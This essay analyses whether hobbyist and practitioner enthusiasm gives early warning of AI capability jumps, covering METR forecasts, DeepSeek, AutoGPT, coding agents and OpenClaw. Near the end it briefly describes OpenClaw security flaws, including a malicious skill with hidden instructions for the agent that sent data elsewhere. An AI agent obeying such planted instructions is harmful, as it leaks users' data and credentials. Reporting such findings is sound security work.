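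Some forecasts for 2026 proved too low within weeks. On 14 January, Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. A month later, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 would have given about 18 hours by the end of the year if the horizon doubled every seven months, and 47 hours if it doubled every four.

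Engineering teams were reorganising around Opus 4.5 in the same weeks, and an analyst who saw this might have chosen the faster trend. This is the best evidence here that the gap signal adds information, but it is a single example chosen with the outcome known. Opus 4.6 also doesn't count as a jump under the six-month rule.

Cotra, also on Planned Obsolescence, predicted an ECI of 169 by the end of 2026. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from the record set in December 2025 gives 170. Both were too low, since Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. A useful gap signal would have warned of that surprise. But METR had recognised the jump in the closely related Mythos 5.2 before ordinary practitioners could use it.

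The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the stricter 80% time horizon in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark on 8 May, before the survey closed, so not everyone answered with the same information.

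None of these exercises tests the gap signal directly. A proper test would give two groups of forecasters the same benchmark scores before each major release and show the gap signal to only one group. If that group's forecasts were no more accurate than the other's over many releases, the signal would have added nothing to the benchmark scores, even if its alarms often came before jumps.

### What happens when people know the measure is watched

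A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, and benchmarks already have this problem. Epoch AI reports that many AI companies optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise the score. The ECI is harder to manipulate because it combines many tests. As Gringras and Salahshoor note, Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards, although these steps don't remove the problem.

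Enthusiasm would be easier to manipulate than a benchmark score. If investors or officials acted on gap alarms, a company could buy stars, give away usage or ask its staff to post about a new model. A company that wanted to avoid an alarm could leak rumours to reporters, since extra coverage raises A and narrows the gap.

Analysts can also go wrong when they guess how companies will try to influence reported scores. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters overestimated how quickly companies' efforts would raise the score.

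The indicator could fail even if everyone were honest, because an alarm could cause the coverage it is supposed to predict. Suppose reporters in the invented example had read about the week 2 alarm and, in response, published 80 articles in week 3 instead of 60. A would have risen to 3 and G would have fallen to 1, ending the alarm. The lead time before newspapers took notice would have shrunk from two weeks to one.

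Keeping the indicator's exact data sources, threshold and window secret would make it harder to manipulate, but outsiders could not check it. Gracia's way of sealing predictions offers a compromise. He publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone altered the file, its fingerprint would change. An observer could publish a fingerprint of the indicator's rules, then reveal the rules after a year of scored alarms. Others could confirm that nobody had changed them, but the observer would probably need new rules for the following year.

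## Open-weight model releases

Hobbyists can download an open-weight model and post their results on the day it comes out, so a gap between their enthusiasm and institutional attention should be easy to spot. The main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some programmers had praised its models for months before 27 January 2025, when the American chip company Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value.

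### The LLaMA leak

Hobbyist work on open-weight models grew rapidly after the weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. By mid-March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, which could run LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions.

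Hobbyists soon produced original research. The first LLaMA models could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, partly because of how they kept track of word order. They represent a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, with a different frequency for each pair:

angle = position × frequency

A text longer than those used in training produces angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output turns to nonsense. In June 2023, a hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev described how to fix this by dividing every position by four. Token 8,000 then gets the angles of position 2,000, which did occur in training. After some further training, the model could use texts of about 8,000 tokens.

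Meta's researchers published the same idea on 27 June and acknowledged kaiokendev's post as concurrent work. Within days, r/LocalLLaMA member bloc97 posted a refinement that worked without further training. Dividing every position by four makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart, because the model uses the highest frequencies to separate them. The refinement left those frequencies almost unchanged and reduced the lowest ones.

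Hobbyists and one of the world's largest technology companies reached the same result within days of each other. But in May, Anthropic had already offered a version of Claude that could handle 100,000 tokens. Hobbyists' excitement in June was a good sign that open-weight models would soon read longer documents, which the best closed models could already do.

### Who takes part

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied what draws people to r/LocalLLaMA, a forum whose members include casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and then closely analysed 134 heavily discussed posts and 2,270 comments.

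Members valued open models for privacy, reliability, fewer refusals and the chance to experiment. Running a model themselves also protected them from a company changing or withdrawing its service. The main deterrents were the time it took to learn the tools and the better performance of closed models in areas such as handling several languages.

Several of these attractions have little to do with a model's capability, so a more permissive licence could set off a burst of posts without any jump in capability. The posts might not come from experienced users either, since at least half of the commenters in the sample commented only once. One researcher did all the coding, and because the study sampled popular posts, it describes members' motives better than it shows how common each one is.

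### DeepSeek V2 and V3

DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023, released its V2 model on 6 May 2024. V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token, which makes it cheap to run. The next day, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that training V2 had taken a twentieth of the computation used for GPT-4 and that Chinese companies were now competitive. A week after the release, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) called V2 "a really good model" in *Import AI 372*.

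*The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), an enthusiast's essay on the discussion site The Motte, described DeepSeek's models as extraordinarily good but said that mostly nobody cared. Despite this praise, the essay expected the company to be "a blip on the radar of history".

Institutions had also paid some attention to DeepSeek. The essay quotes a *Financial Times* report on High-Flyer. *What DeepSeek Achieved* (Liu and Qu, 2025) reports that V2 set off a price war in China, in which ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu AI cut their prices. DeepSeek's competitors therefore reacted long before American investors did.

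V3 drew a much larger response. DeepSeek put the model's weights online on 25 December 2024 without an announcement, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote that day that the release looked "very significant". A preview had already scored 48.4% on Paul Gauthier's coding leaderboard, placing second behind OpenAI's o1 and ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

DeepSeek published its V3 paper on 26 December and estimated that training cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours at $2 an hour. Willison pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, who thought V3 would be a highly impressive piece of engineering if it passed people's informal tests.

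A post on r/LocalLLaMA about whether DeepSeek V3 beat GPT-4o at a tenth of the price had a score of 785 and 203 comments, according to AI News' *not much happened today* (2024). Few of those voters can have run V3 at home, since its files took up 688 gigabytes. Most must have used DeepSeek's cheap online service or relied on published scores.

Informal tests gave mixed results. *Deekseek v3 the six million dollar model* collects reports from the last days of December. One programmer said that V3 wrote a difficult piece of code on the first attempt after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed. In another user's test of instruction following on 10,000 short prompts, V3 scored 51.7%, about the same as GPT-4o's 52% but well below Sonnet's 64.9%. Others complained that V3 got stuck repeating itself. The article concludes that V3 was plausibly as good as GPT-4o, worse than Sonnet, and remarkably cheap.

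The press covered DeepSeek's V3 soon after practitioners noticed it. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) appeared on 26 December, and CNBC covered the model within days, so any remaining gap in attention was between practitioners and investors.

### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that day that a non-American company was keeping OpenAI's original mission alive. DeepSeek's free app, released five days before R1, reached the top of Apple's US app chart.

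A week after R1's release, shares in the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom fell 16.86% and 17.40% respectively, according to Liu and Qu. Meta's shares rose 1.91%. This suggests that investors saw cheaper AI as more of a threat to companies that sell chips than to companies that buy them.

Government restrictions followed within days. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* also describes an Irish inquiry and a notice barring US congressional offices from using DeepSeek for official work. The European regulators were worried about users' data, so their actions are weak evidence that governments had noticed a new ability.

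How long practitioners were ahead of the market depends on which release is used as the starting point. The table also applies two possible time limits for counting a signal as a successful warning of the fall.

| Release | Response from practitioners | Days before Nvidia's fall | Limit of four weeks | Limit of five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, 6 May 2024 | Praise from a few specialists | 266 (about nine months) | Fails | Fails |
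| V3, 26 December 2024 | Hundreds of votes and comments | 32 | Fails | Succeeds |
| R1, 20 January 2025 | Widespread excitement | 7 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The nine-month lead is the least convincing. A few experts admired V2, but there is little evidence of a burst of enthusiasm. The warning would also have been useless to an investor, because Nvidia's shares were worth more even after they fell than when V2 came out.

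There is a good case for measuring the lead from V3's release. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published on 31 January, identified the $6 million training cost as the week's main headline, and that figure came from the V3 paper. Investors who sold because of it were reacting to something practitioners had discussed for a month. But R1 and the app also gave investors new information, so the seven-day lead measured from R1's release is defensible too. In both cases practitioners were ahead of the market's reaction, which doesn't show that they foresaw a gain in what AI could do.

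### A jump in cost or in capability?

None of the three models was the most capable available. V2 scored 121 on the ECI (Epoch AI, *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)*), about a year's progress behind the version of GPT-4 Turbo released a month earlier. V3 roughly matched GPT-4o on four tests run by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, but GPT-4o had come out seven months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that V3 trailed the first closed model to reach its level by 9.8 months, the widest gap it reports for any model that set a new open-weight record.

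R1 came much closer, reaching a level that a closed model had first reached 130 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days before R1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes R1's success to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. The jump in capability had come with OpenAI's reasoning models in September, and R1 let people download something similar.

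The case for a sudden drop in cost is stronger. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, or perhaps tenfold. At those rates, an elevenfold reduction would take 12 to 21 months, yet V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B. However, that Llama model was an inefficient one to compare against, because it used all its parameters for every token. Developers of closed models also rarely publish their training costs, so DeepSeek may not have been the first to train this cheaply.

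The $5.576 million covered only the chip time for the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. These omissions don't undermine the comparison with Llama, which also counted only chip time, but they made the figure a poor basis for headlines about what it costs to build an AI company.

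Users did save money with DeepSeek's models. The company's regular price for V3 was $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1's output cost over 90% less than o1's.

Low prices can't fully explain the excitement either. A month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, that was cheaper than R1 and scored higher on the three benchmarks Google reported. Patel and colleagues noted that it had received none of the hype. They suggested that Google had marketed it badly and that R1 benefited from being a surprise from China. R1 also came with open weights and a detailed paper, which hobbyists value in themselves.

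The DeepSeek releases count as false alarms for a capability jump under the scoring definitions, because none of them set a new ECI record and no jump at the frontier followed within weeks. The excitement over V3 was still reasonable, since the model offered roughly GPT-4o's abilities at about a tenth of the price.

### What happened afterwards

Nvidia's shares recovered by about 9% the day after the fall, and Cloutier and colleagues write that the wider AI investment trade also recovered quickly. Practitioners had been early to see that DeepSeek was good, but that didn't mean the world would need fewer chips.

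Use of DeepSeek's models grew mainly through other companies' hosting services. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) reported that by July 2025, traffic to DeepSeek's own website was lower than at R1's release, while use of R1 and V3 through outside hosts had risen nearly twentyfold. DeepSeek's own service was slow to respond and accepted shorter inputs than some others. An observer who tracked only the company's website would have concluded that interest was fading.

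Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That claim is hard to reconcile with a twentyfold rise in token use, although token counts can't show what people used the model for.

Later DeepSeek releases drew less reaction. In March 2025, the company put an improved V3 online without an announcement, and Willison was the first to report it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A practitioner was again ahead of the press, this time by hours, but no comparable sell-off followed.

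When DeepSeek released previews of V4 in April 2026, Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) described the model as almost at the frontier for a fraction of the price. Much the same description would have fitted V3, but this time DeepSeek was not the leading open-weight developer. V4 Pro scored 52 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), behind two other Chinese open-weight models on 54 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 60.

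Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 moved markets almost immediately in July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. The company had not yet published the weights, so investors reacted before any hobbyist could download the model. This left no time for the kind of month-long discussion that followed V3.

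### Reflection 70B

Practitioners can also get excited about a model that doesn't work as promised. On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who later wrote "Something Big Is Happening", announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained to notice and correct its own mistakes before answering. The scores he published for it beat GPT-4o's on several benchmarks, and the announcement spread quickly among developers.

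Because the weights were public, other people could test the model. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said that the upload had gone wrong and gave testers private access to another version. That version did better, but they couldn't inspect its weights. Members of r/LocalLLaMA compared the public weights with Meta's and reported that they looked more like the older Llama 3. Shumer apologised on 10 September. In October, his collaborator Sahil Chaudhary published new results that were lower than the original ones on several benchmarks.

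A week after Shumer announced Reflection 70B, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the few models that count as a jump. A rule that counts excitement as a successful warning if any jump follows within four weeks would therefore count the excitement over Reflection 70B as a success. To record it as a false alarm, the rule must also require that the jump come from the model people are excited about.

An observer could also wait for an independent test before raising an alarm. Gauthier's leaderboard provided such a result on V3's first day, so waiting would have delayed the alarm very little. If the test had taken five days, an alarm about V3 would still have come nearly four weeks before the market reacted, but an alarm about R1 would have come only two days before, instead of seven.

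### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model that matched or beat an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

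Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on the ECI, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. The choice of benchmark matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a public test, so three months may be too short an estimate for real work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, but they preferred Fable for their daily work.

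The delay has been getting shorter. In the same analysis, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Interconnects describes a "perpetual catch-up" in which closed models keep making new tasks possible, though open models could conceivably catch up completely. Counting companies' unreleased models makes the gap larger.

Open-weight releases can still contribute to gains at the frontier. DeepSeek-V2 introduced a way of compressing the key-value cache, the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, cutting its memory use by about 93%. Patel and colleagues reported that this attracted the attention of many leading American companies, and they expected Western developers to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. Enthusiasm for a new method might therefore come before a frontier gain. However, companies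 with closed models rarely say which methods they use, so outsiders would struggle to date the gain or trace it to DeepSeek.

Excitement about an open-weight model usually concerns an ability that customers of closed models have had for months. It is better evidence that the ability will spread to people who need a cheap, private or adaptable model than that the frontier will soon advance. Analysts can partly predict that spread without following hobbyists, by adding three to six months to the date a closed model reaches a given level. Enthusiasm may be more useful for predicting which open model people will adopt. In April 2026, for example, the top three open models were within two points of each other on Artificial Analysis' index, so the scores gave little reason to expect one to become more popular than the others.

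## Agent frameworks and coding agents

AutoGPT, an agent framework from spring 2023, gained 100,000 GitHub stars in about three weeks, although it rarely finished the tasks people gave it. In the winter of 2025–26, programmers got excited about coding agents that had become reliable enough for daily work. Another burst of enthusiasm soon followed around OpenClaw, a personal assistant that ran on models already available to the public. Such bursts can give early warning of different things, depending partly on whether the model or the software around it has just changed.

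### How AutoGPT worked

The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* explains that AutoGPT called existing models in a loop so that they could keep working towards a goal. In Richards's first demonstration, the goal was to run businesses that would increase the user's net worth.

Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, shows one step from an attempt to build a to-do-list website. Each turn of the loop went roughly like this:

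1. The program sent GPT-4 the goal, the commands it could use and notes from earlier steps.
2. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. In Xiao's example, the criticism was "None" and the command was a Google search for the latest version of a programming tool.
3. The user approved the command, approved several steps at once or typed some feedback.
4. The program ran the command and saved the result for the next turn.

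GPT-4 had to read thousands of tokens at every step, which made the loop expensive. Xiao assumed that each step used all 8,000 tokens the model could handle, with 6,400 going in and 1,600 coming out. At OpenAI's prices per thousand tokens, one step cost:

6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288

A small task of 50 steps would therefore cost $14.40. AutoGPT also could not save a successful series of steps for reuse, so someone who had spent $14.40 finding a Christmas recipe would have to pay the same again to find a Thanksgiving one.

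### Stars, headlines and results

AutoGPT had 2,104 GitHub stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them added that day, according to Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion...* (2023). Xiao put the total at 44,000 on 13 April. Tech Garden listed 59,090 stars on 14 April (*Explore the Most Popular Projects...*, 2023) and 67,717 the next day. The project passed 100,000 on 21 April. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* notes that this was more than the programming language Go had, but calls the usefulness of such agents for real tasks "unclear".

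Any gap between practitioners and the press lasted only a few days. Vice covered agents of this kind on 4 April, and Fox News wrote on 10 April about ChaosGPT, a version whose user had told it to destroy humanity. Fortune (2023) followed on 15 April. Most of the stars came after Vice's article, so news coverage may have led to some of them.

GitHub stars can be weak evidence of what a project can do. Sequoia Capital counted 12,000 for BabyAGI, a similar project that Yohei Nakajima, an investor who was new to GitHub, released on 2 April with fewer than 150 lines of code. Fortune reports that his original version didn't carry out its tasks, though other developers soon extended it.

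People who ran AutoGPT mostly reported disappointing results. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he allowed that some people found it useful for market research. The agent tended to get distracted, repeat itself and leave work half done. Xiao cites users whose agents were still stuck in a loop after running all night. On 23 April, a developer who blogs at Thought Eddies described a third attempt, in which the agent did a lot but accomplished little.

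Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, later measured the problem. They prepared 466 questions that people find simple but that usually take several steps. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions generally need no more than five steps, level 2 questions need roughly five to ten, and level 3 questions can need any number. The percentages of correct answers were:

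| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person chose | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.7 |

The last column weights each level by its number of questions. AutoGPT scored only half a percentage point more than GPT-4 alone, doing better on the easiest questions and worse on the next level. It was also slower than a person, averaging 7.6 minutes on a level 1 question compared with 6.8. Mialon and colleagues suggest that AutoGPT's prompts and settings may have held GPT-4 back. One of them worked for AutoGPT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

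The loop could work on narrower tasks. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) tested several models in a similar agent. The agent did best with GPT-4, beating earlier systems designed specifically for the tasks.

### False alarm or early warning?

The simplest reading is that AutoGPT was a false alarm. Huge numbers of practitioners starred it on GitHub, but most who reported their results got little useful work from it, and dependable agents did not arrive in the following months.

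On the opposite reading, the enthusiasts were right but more than two years early. Modern coding agents use the same basic loop. Some observers also recognised what was missing. Latent Space pointed to GPT-4's weakness at planning and said reliable agents would probably need better models. Mowshowitz predicted that agents would stay severely limited in the short term and become much more robust with the next generation of models. He roughly guessed that economically important effects would start with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that model was slow to arrive.

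Those predictions have proved a more reliable signal than the star count. Mowshowitz and Latent Space had looked at how the systems worked and where they failed, so they could have reached the same conclusions if AutoGPT had received 10,000 stars instead of 100,000.

Agents became dependable at different times for different tasks. Many programmers say coding agents became dependable in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, 970 days after AutoGPT's release. On more general tasks, the best system listed on Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, which used a model from May 2025, answered 65% of GAIA's public questions. On 3 June 2026, GAIA's own leaderboard recorded a system that answered 93.4% of the private questions, slightly above the human average, though that leaderboard shows only each system's best run.

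The choice between the two readings comes down to the period fixed in advance. With a limit of four weeks or one year, AutoGPT was a false alarm. With a limit of three years, it was a correct warning of dependable agents. But a three-year limit would also make almost any burst look successful if any capability jump counted as a hit. If jumps occur independently in one month in twelve, the chance that 36 months contain at least one is:

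1 − (11/12)^36 ≈ 96%

The chance for a single month is about 8%, so a hit within a month is much stronger evidence. A warning's usefulness also depends on who receives it. A company that handed its work to agents in April 2023 would have regretted it. A university planning a four-year computing degree could have used the news that agents were coming if it also had a rough date, but the star count didn't provide one. AutoGPT was a false alarm as a signal meant to give weeks or months of notice.

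### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Coding agents produced a slower burst that began with people using the tools. The main dates were:

| Date | Event | Days after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic introduces Claude Code | −273 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| 19 December 2025 | METR adds Opus 4.5 to its time-horizon page | 25 |
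| 4 January 2026 | Simon Willison describes an "inflection point" | 41 |
| 9 January 2026 | The trade publication LeadDev reports the change | 46 |
| First week of February 2026 | Investors sell software shares heavily | About 70 |
| 18 February 2026 | Willison links to Paul Ford's *New York Times* essay | 86 |
| 26 February 2026 | Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy's statement | 94 |

Even attentive practitioners took a while to see what had changed. Willison wrote about Opus 4.5 on the day it came out, but the title of his post was about how hard it had become to evaluate new models. He and many others spent the December holidays experimenting. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) likewise says that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy with their jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models.

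On 4 January, Willison wrote that small improvements had tipped the models over "an invisible capability line", opening up many harder coding problems. He named Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the November models responsible, although GPT-5.2 came out in December. In later accounts he named GPT-5.1 instead. This minor slip shows why observers should take release dates from the companies rather than from practitioners' memories.

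The trade press followed five days later, when LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quoted several developers. One of them, Willison, was impressed that the models could call tools for hours without getting worse. He said they still made things up but could easily fix the resulting errors when he asked.

General newspapers took longer to react. Willison gathered some of the later reactions in *10 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"* (2026), including Ford's essay for the *New York Times*. Ford wrote that Claude Code had suddenly got much better in November and that he had since been finishing side projects neglected for a decade or longer. He estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for a data-conversion job he had just done for a friend. Ford used to run a software services firm, so his essay is another practitioner's testimony and weaker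 evidence that reporters had noticed the change themselves.

Karpathy said, with some qualifications, that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The next day, Willison linked to an essay by Max Woolf, a sceptic who had tried to defeat the new models with tasks that would take him months. The models kept completing them correctly. Woolf complained that he couldn't describe the improvement publicly without sounding like he was promoting AI.

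If practitioner enthusiasm is dated from Willison's note, it came about six weeks after the release, four weeks before share prices fell and six weeks before Ford's essay. But METR published its measurement of Opus 4.5 sixteen days before the note, so an analyst waiting for prominent practitioners to announce a change would have heard about that result first.

### A threshold without a jump

METR's result did not show a break in the trend. Its estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, which is 1.08 doublings in 109 days. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, there would have been 0.90, so Opus 4.5 was only about three weeks ahead of that trend. No new ECI record that winter was large enough to count as a jump either.

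METR's formula helps explain how a gain this ordinary could change people's working habits. With a steepness of 1, a model's chance of completing a one-hour task is h / (h + 1), where h is its time horizon in hours. That gives success rates of 70% for GPT-5 and 83% for Opus 4.5.

Suppose it takes a programmer 35 minutes to write the instructions and check the result of a task that would take an hour by hand. If the model fails, sorting out the mess and doing the work takes another 90 minutes. The average time is then:

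35 + 90 × P(failure)

The average falls from about 62 minutes with GPT-5, when writing the code by hand is faster, to about 50 minutes with Opus 4.5, when delegating the task saves time. These times are invented, but Willison describes a similar change in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), where he calls the November models incremental improvements that made coding agents reliable enough for daily use.

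Under a strict scoring rule, the excitement of that winter was therefore a false alarm for a capability jump. But practitioners were right that coding agents had crossed a reliability threshold, and they said so before most of the general coverage. Their behaviour changed too. Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, who has programmed for nearly four decades, as saying that he wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025. Claude Code's share of public commits rose about sevenfold between September and March.

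### Did the model or the tool change?

Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison says he had to correct it too often before then to use it every day. With the new model, the first result was generally right. OpenAI's Codex agent also received new models that month and became reliable for many of his tasks. Two separate tools improved when their models changed, which suggests that the models were the cause.

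Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is a plausible explanation for the models' improvement. Willison (2026) says in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that both companies had spent most of 2025 on it. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Code suits this method because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests.

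Other things changed over the same period. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models more effectively and that the tools and safeguards around them had improved. The holidays also gave programmers time to practise. Someone who first tried Claude Code seriously in December might also have found that it worked well if they had tried it in October.

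Practitioners disagreed about which model had made the difference. Willison credited GPT-5.1, while Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, called the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive". Both could be right, because programmers with harder tasks would have to wait for a more capable model.

The holidays explain the timing of the enthusiasm better than they explain the improvement itself. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in March, programmers might have needed longer than six weeks to find out what it could do, so the delay in this case is a poor basis for a general rule.

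Some of the excitement also went too far. Willison admits to a short spell of what he calls "LLM psychosis", in which he started wildly ambitious projects to see how much the agents could do. One was a version of JavaScript written in Python, which he describes as buggy, slow and insecure. The projects from that holiday were evidence that the agents could produce a lot of working code, but not that anyone needed it, and he later quietly abandoned quite a few of them.

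Researchers could separate the model's effect from the tool's by running Opus 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in both the September and January versions of Claude Code, with the same tasks and instructions. If Opus did much better than Sonnet in both versions, the model caused most of the improvement. If both models did better in the January version, the tool caused some of it. Anthropic reported that its testers could now do tasks that had been nearly impossible with Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier, but the company had a commercial interest in promoting the new model.

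### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw reversed the situation, combining new software with models that people could already use. Steinberger made the first commit to the project, then called Warelay, on 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5. (One post by Willison gives the date as 25 November.) The project later became Clawdbot, then Moltbot and finally OpenClaw.

The program runs continuously on the user's computer and connects a language model to files, email, a web browser and messaging apps. The user can send it instructions through WhatsApp. Every 30 minutes, it reads a checklist and decides whether to act, so it can start work without a new request. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the program's default models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and users could choose many others.

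OpenClaw attracted little notice for two months, until a post on Hacker News in late January 2026. UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) reports that it then gained 60,000 GitHub stars in 72 hours. Willison counted 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors on 15 February. By March it had 247,000 stars, according to UN University. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

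Commits normally take more effort than stars, but AI agents have narrowed that difference. UN University quotes Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that Steinberger built OpenClaw essentially alone with AI agents. When agents write much of the code, 10,000 commits are weaker evidence of how much human effort a project attracted. Buying a computer is better evidence of commitment, and Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought them to run their agents.

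Businesses also reacted quickly. AI.com's founder had paid $70 million for the domain name, and by mid-February the company had run a Super Bowl advertisement and was promoting an easy version of OpenClaw. Willison found that visitors to its site could only reserve a username. Steinberger announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht designed Moltbook, a discussion site where OpenClaw agents were supposed to write and read the posts. By the end of the first week, users had directed more than a million agents to open accounts. The agents filled the site with manifestos, stories about their lives and spam.

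Moltbook drew a lot of press attention, and some reports mistook it for a new ability, comparing it to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. *Agents Unleashed* rejects the comparison, noting that the posts were little different from text that language models had produced since GPT-3. Users' prompts and the descriptions in the agents' memory files also shaped what the agents wrote. The number of accounts was a poor measure of enthusiasm, because one person could direct several agents to register.

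### Security findings and official reactions

OpenClaw could read private files, spend money and act without supervision, so mistakes in its design had serious consequences. UN University describes a flaw, made public in January, that scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. If a user opened a malicious link, a website could steal their login credentials and run commands on the computer. Researchers at the network company Cisco also found an add-on that secretly sent data elsewhere and contained hidden instructions for the agent.

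Such add-ons, known as skills, multiplied faster than people could check them. Adela (2026), in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*, counted more than 3,000 in OpenClaw's public directory and reported that a significant number were spam, duplicates or malicious. By March the directory held over 13,700. Badly configured copies of OpenClaw exposed the secret keys people use to pay for AI models, and Moltbook exposed millions more keys. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

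UN University reports that the Chinese government moved in March to stop state agencies and state-owned companies from running OpenClaw, citing security concerns. It also reports that, in the same week, Tencent announced products built on OpenClaw, and local governments in Shenzhen and other manufacturing centres published draft measures to support businesses that used it. Nvidia announced a security layer for OpenClaw that month.

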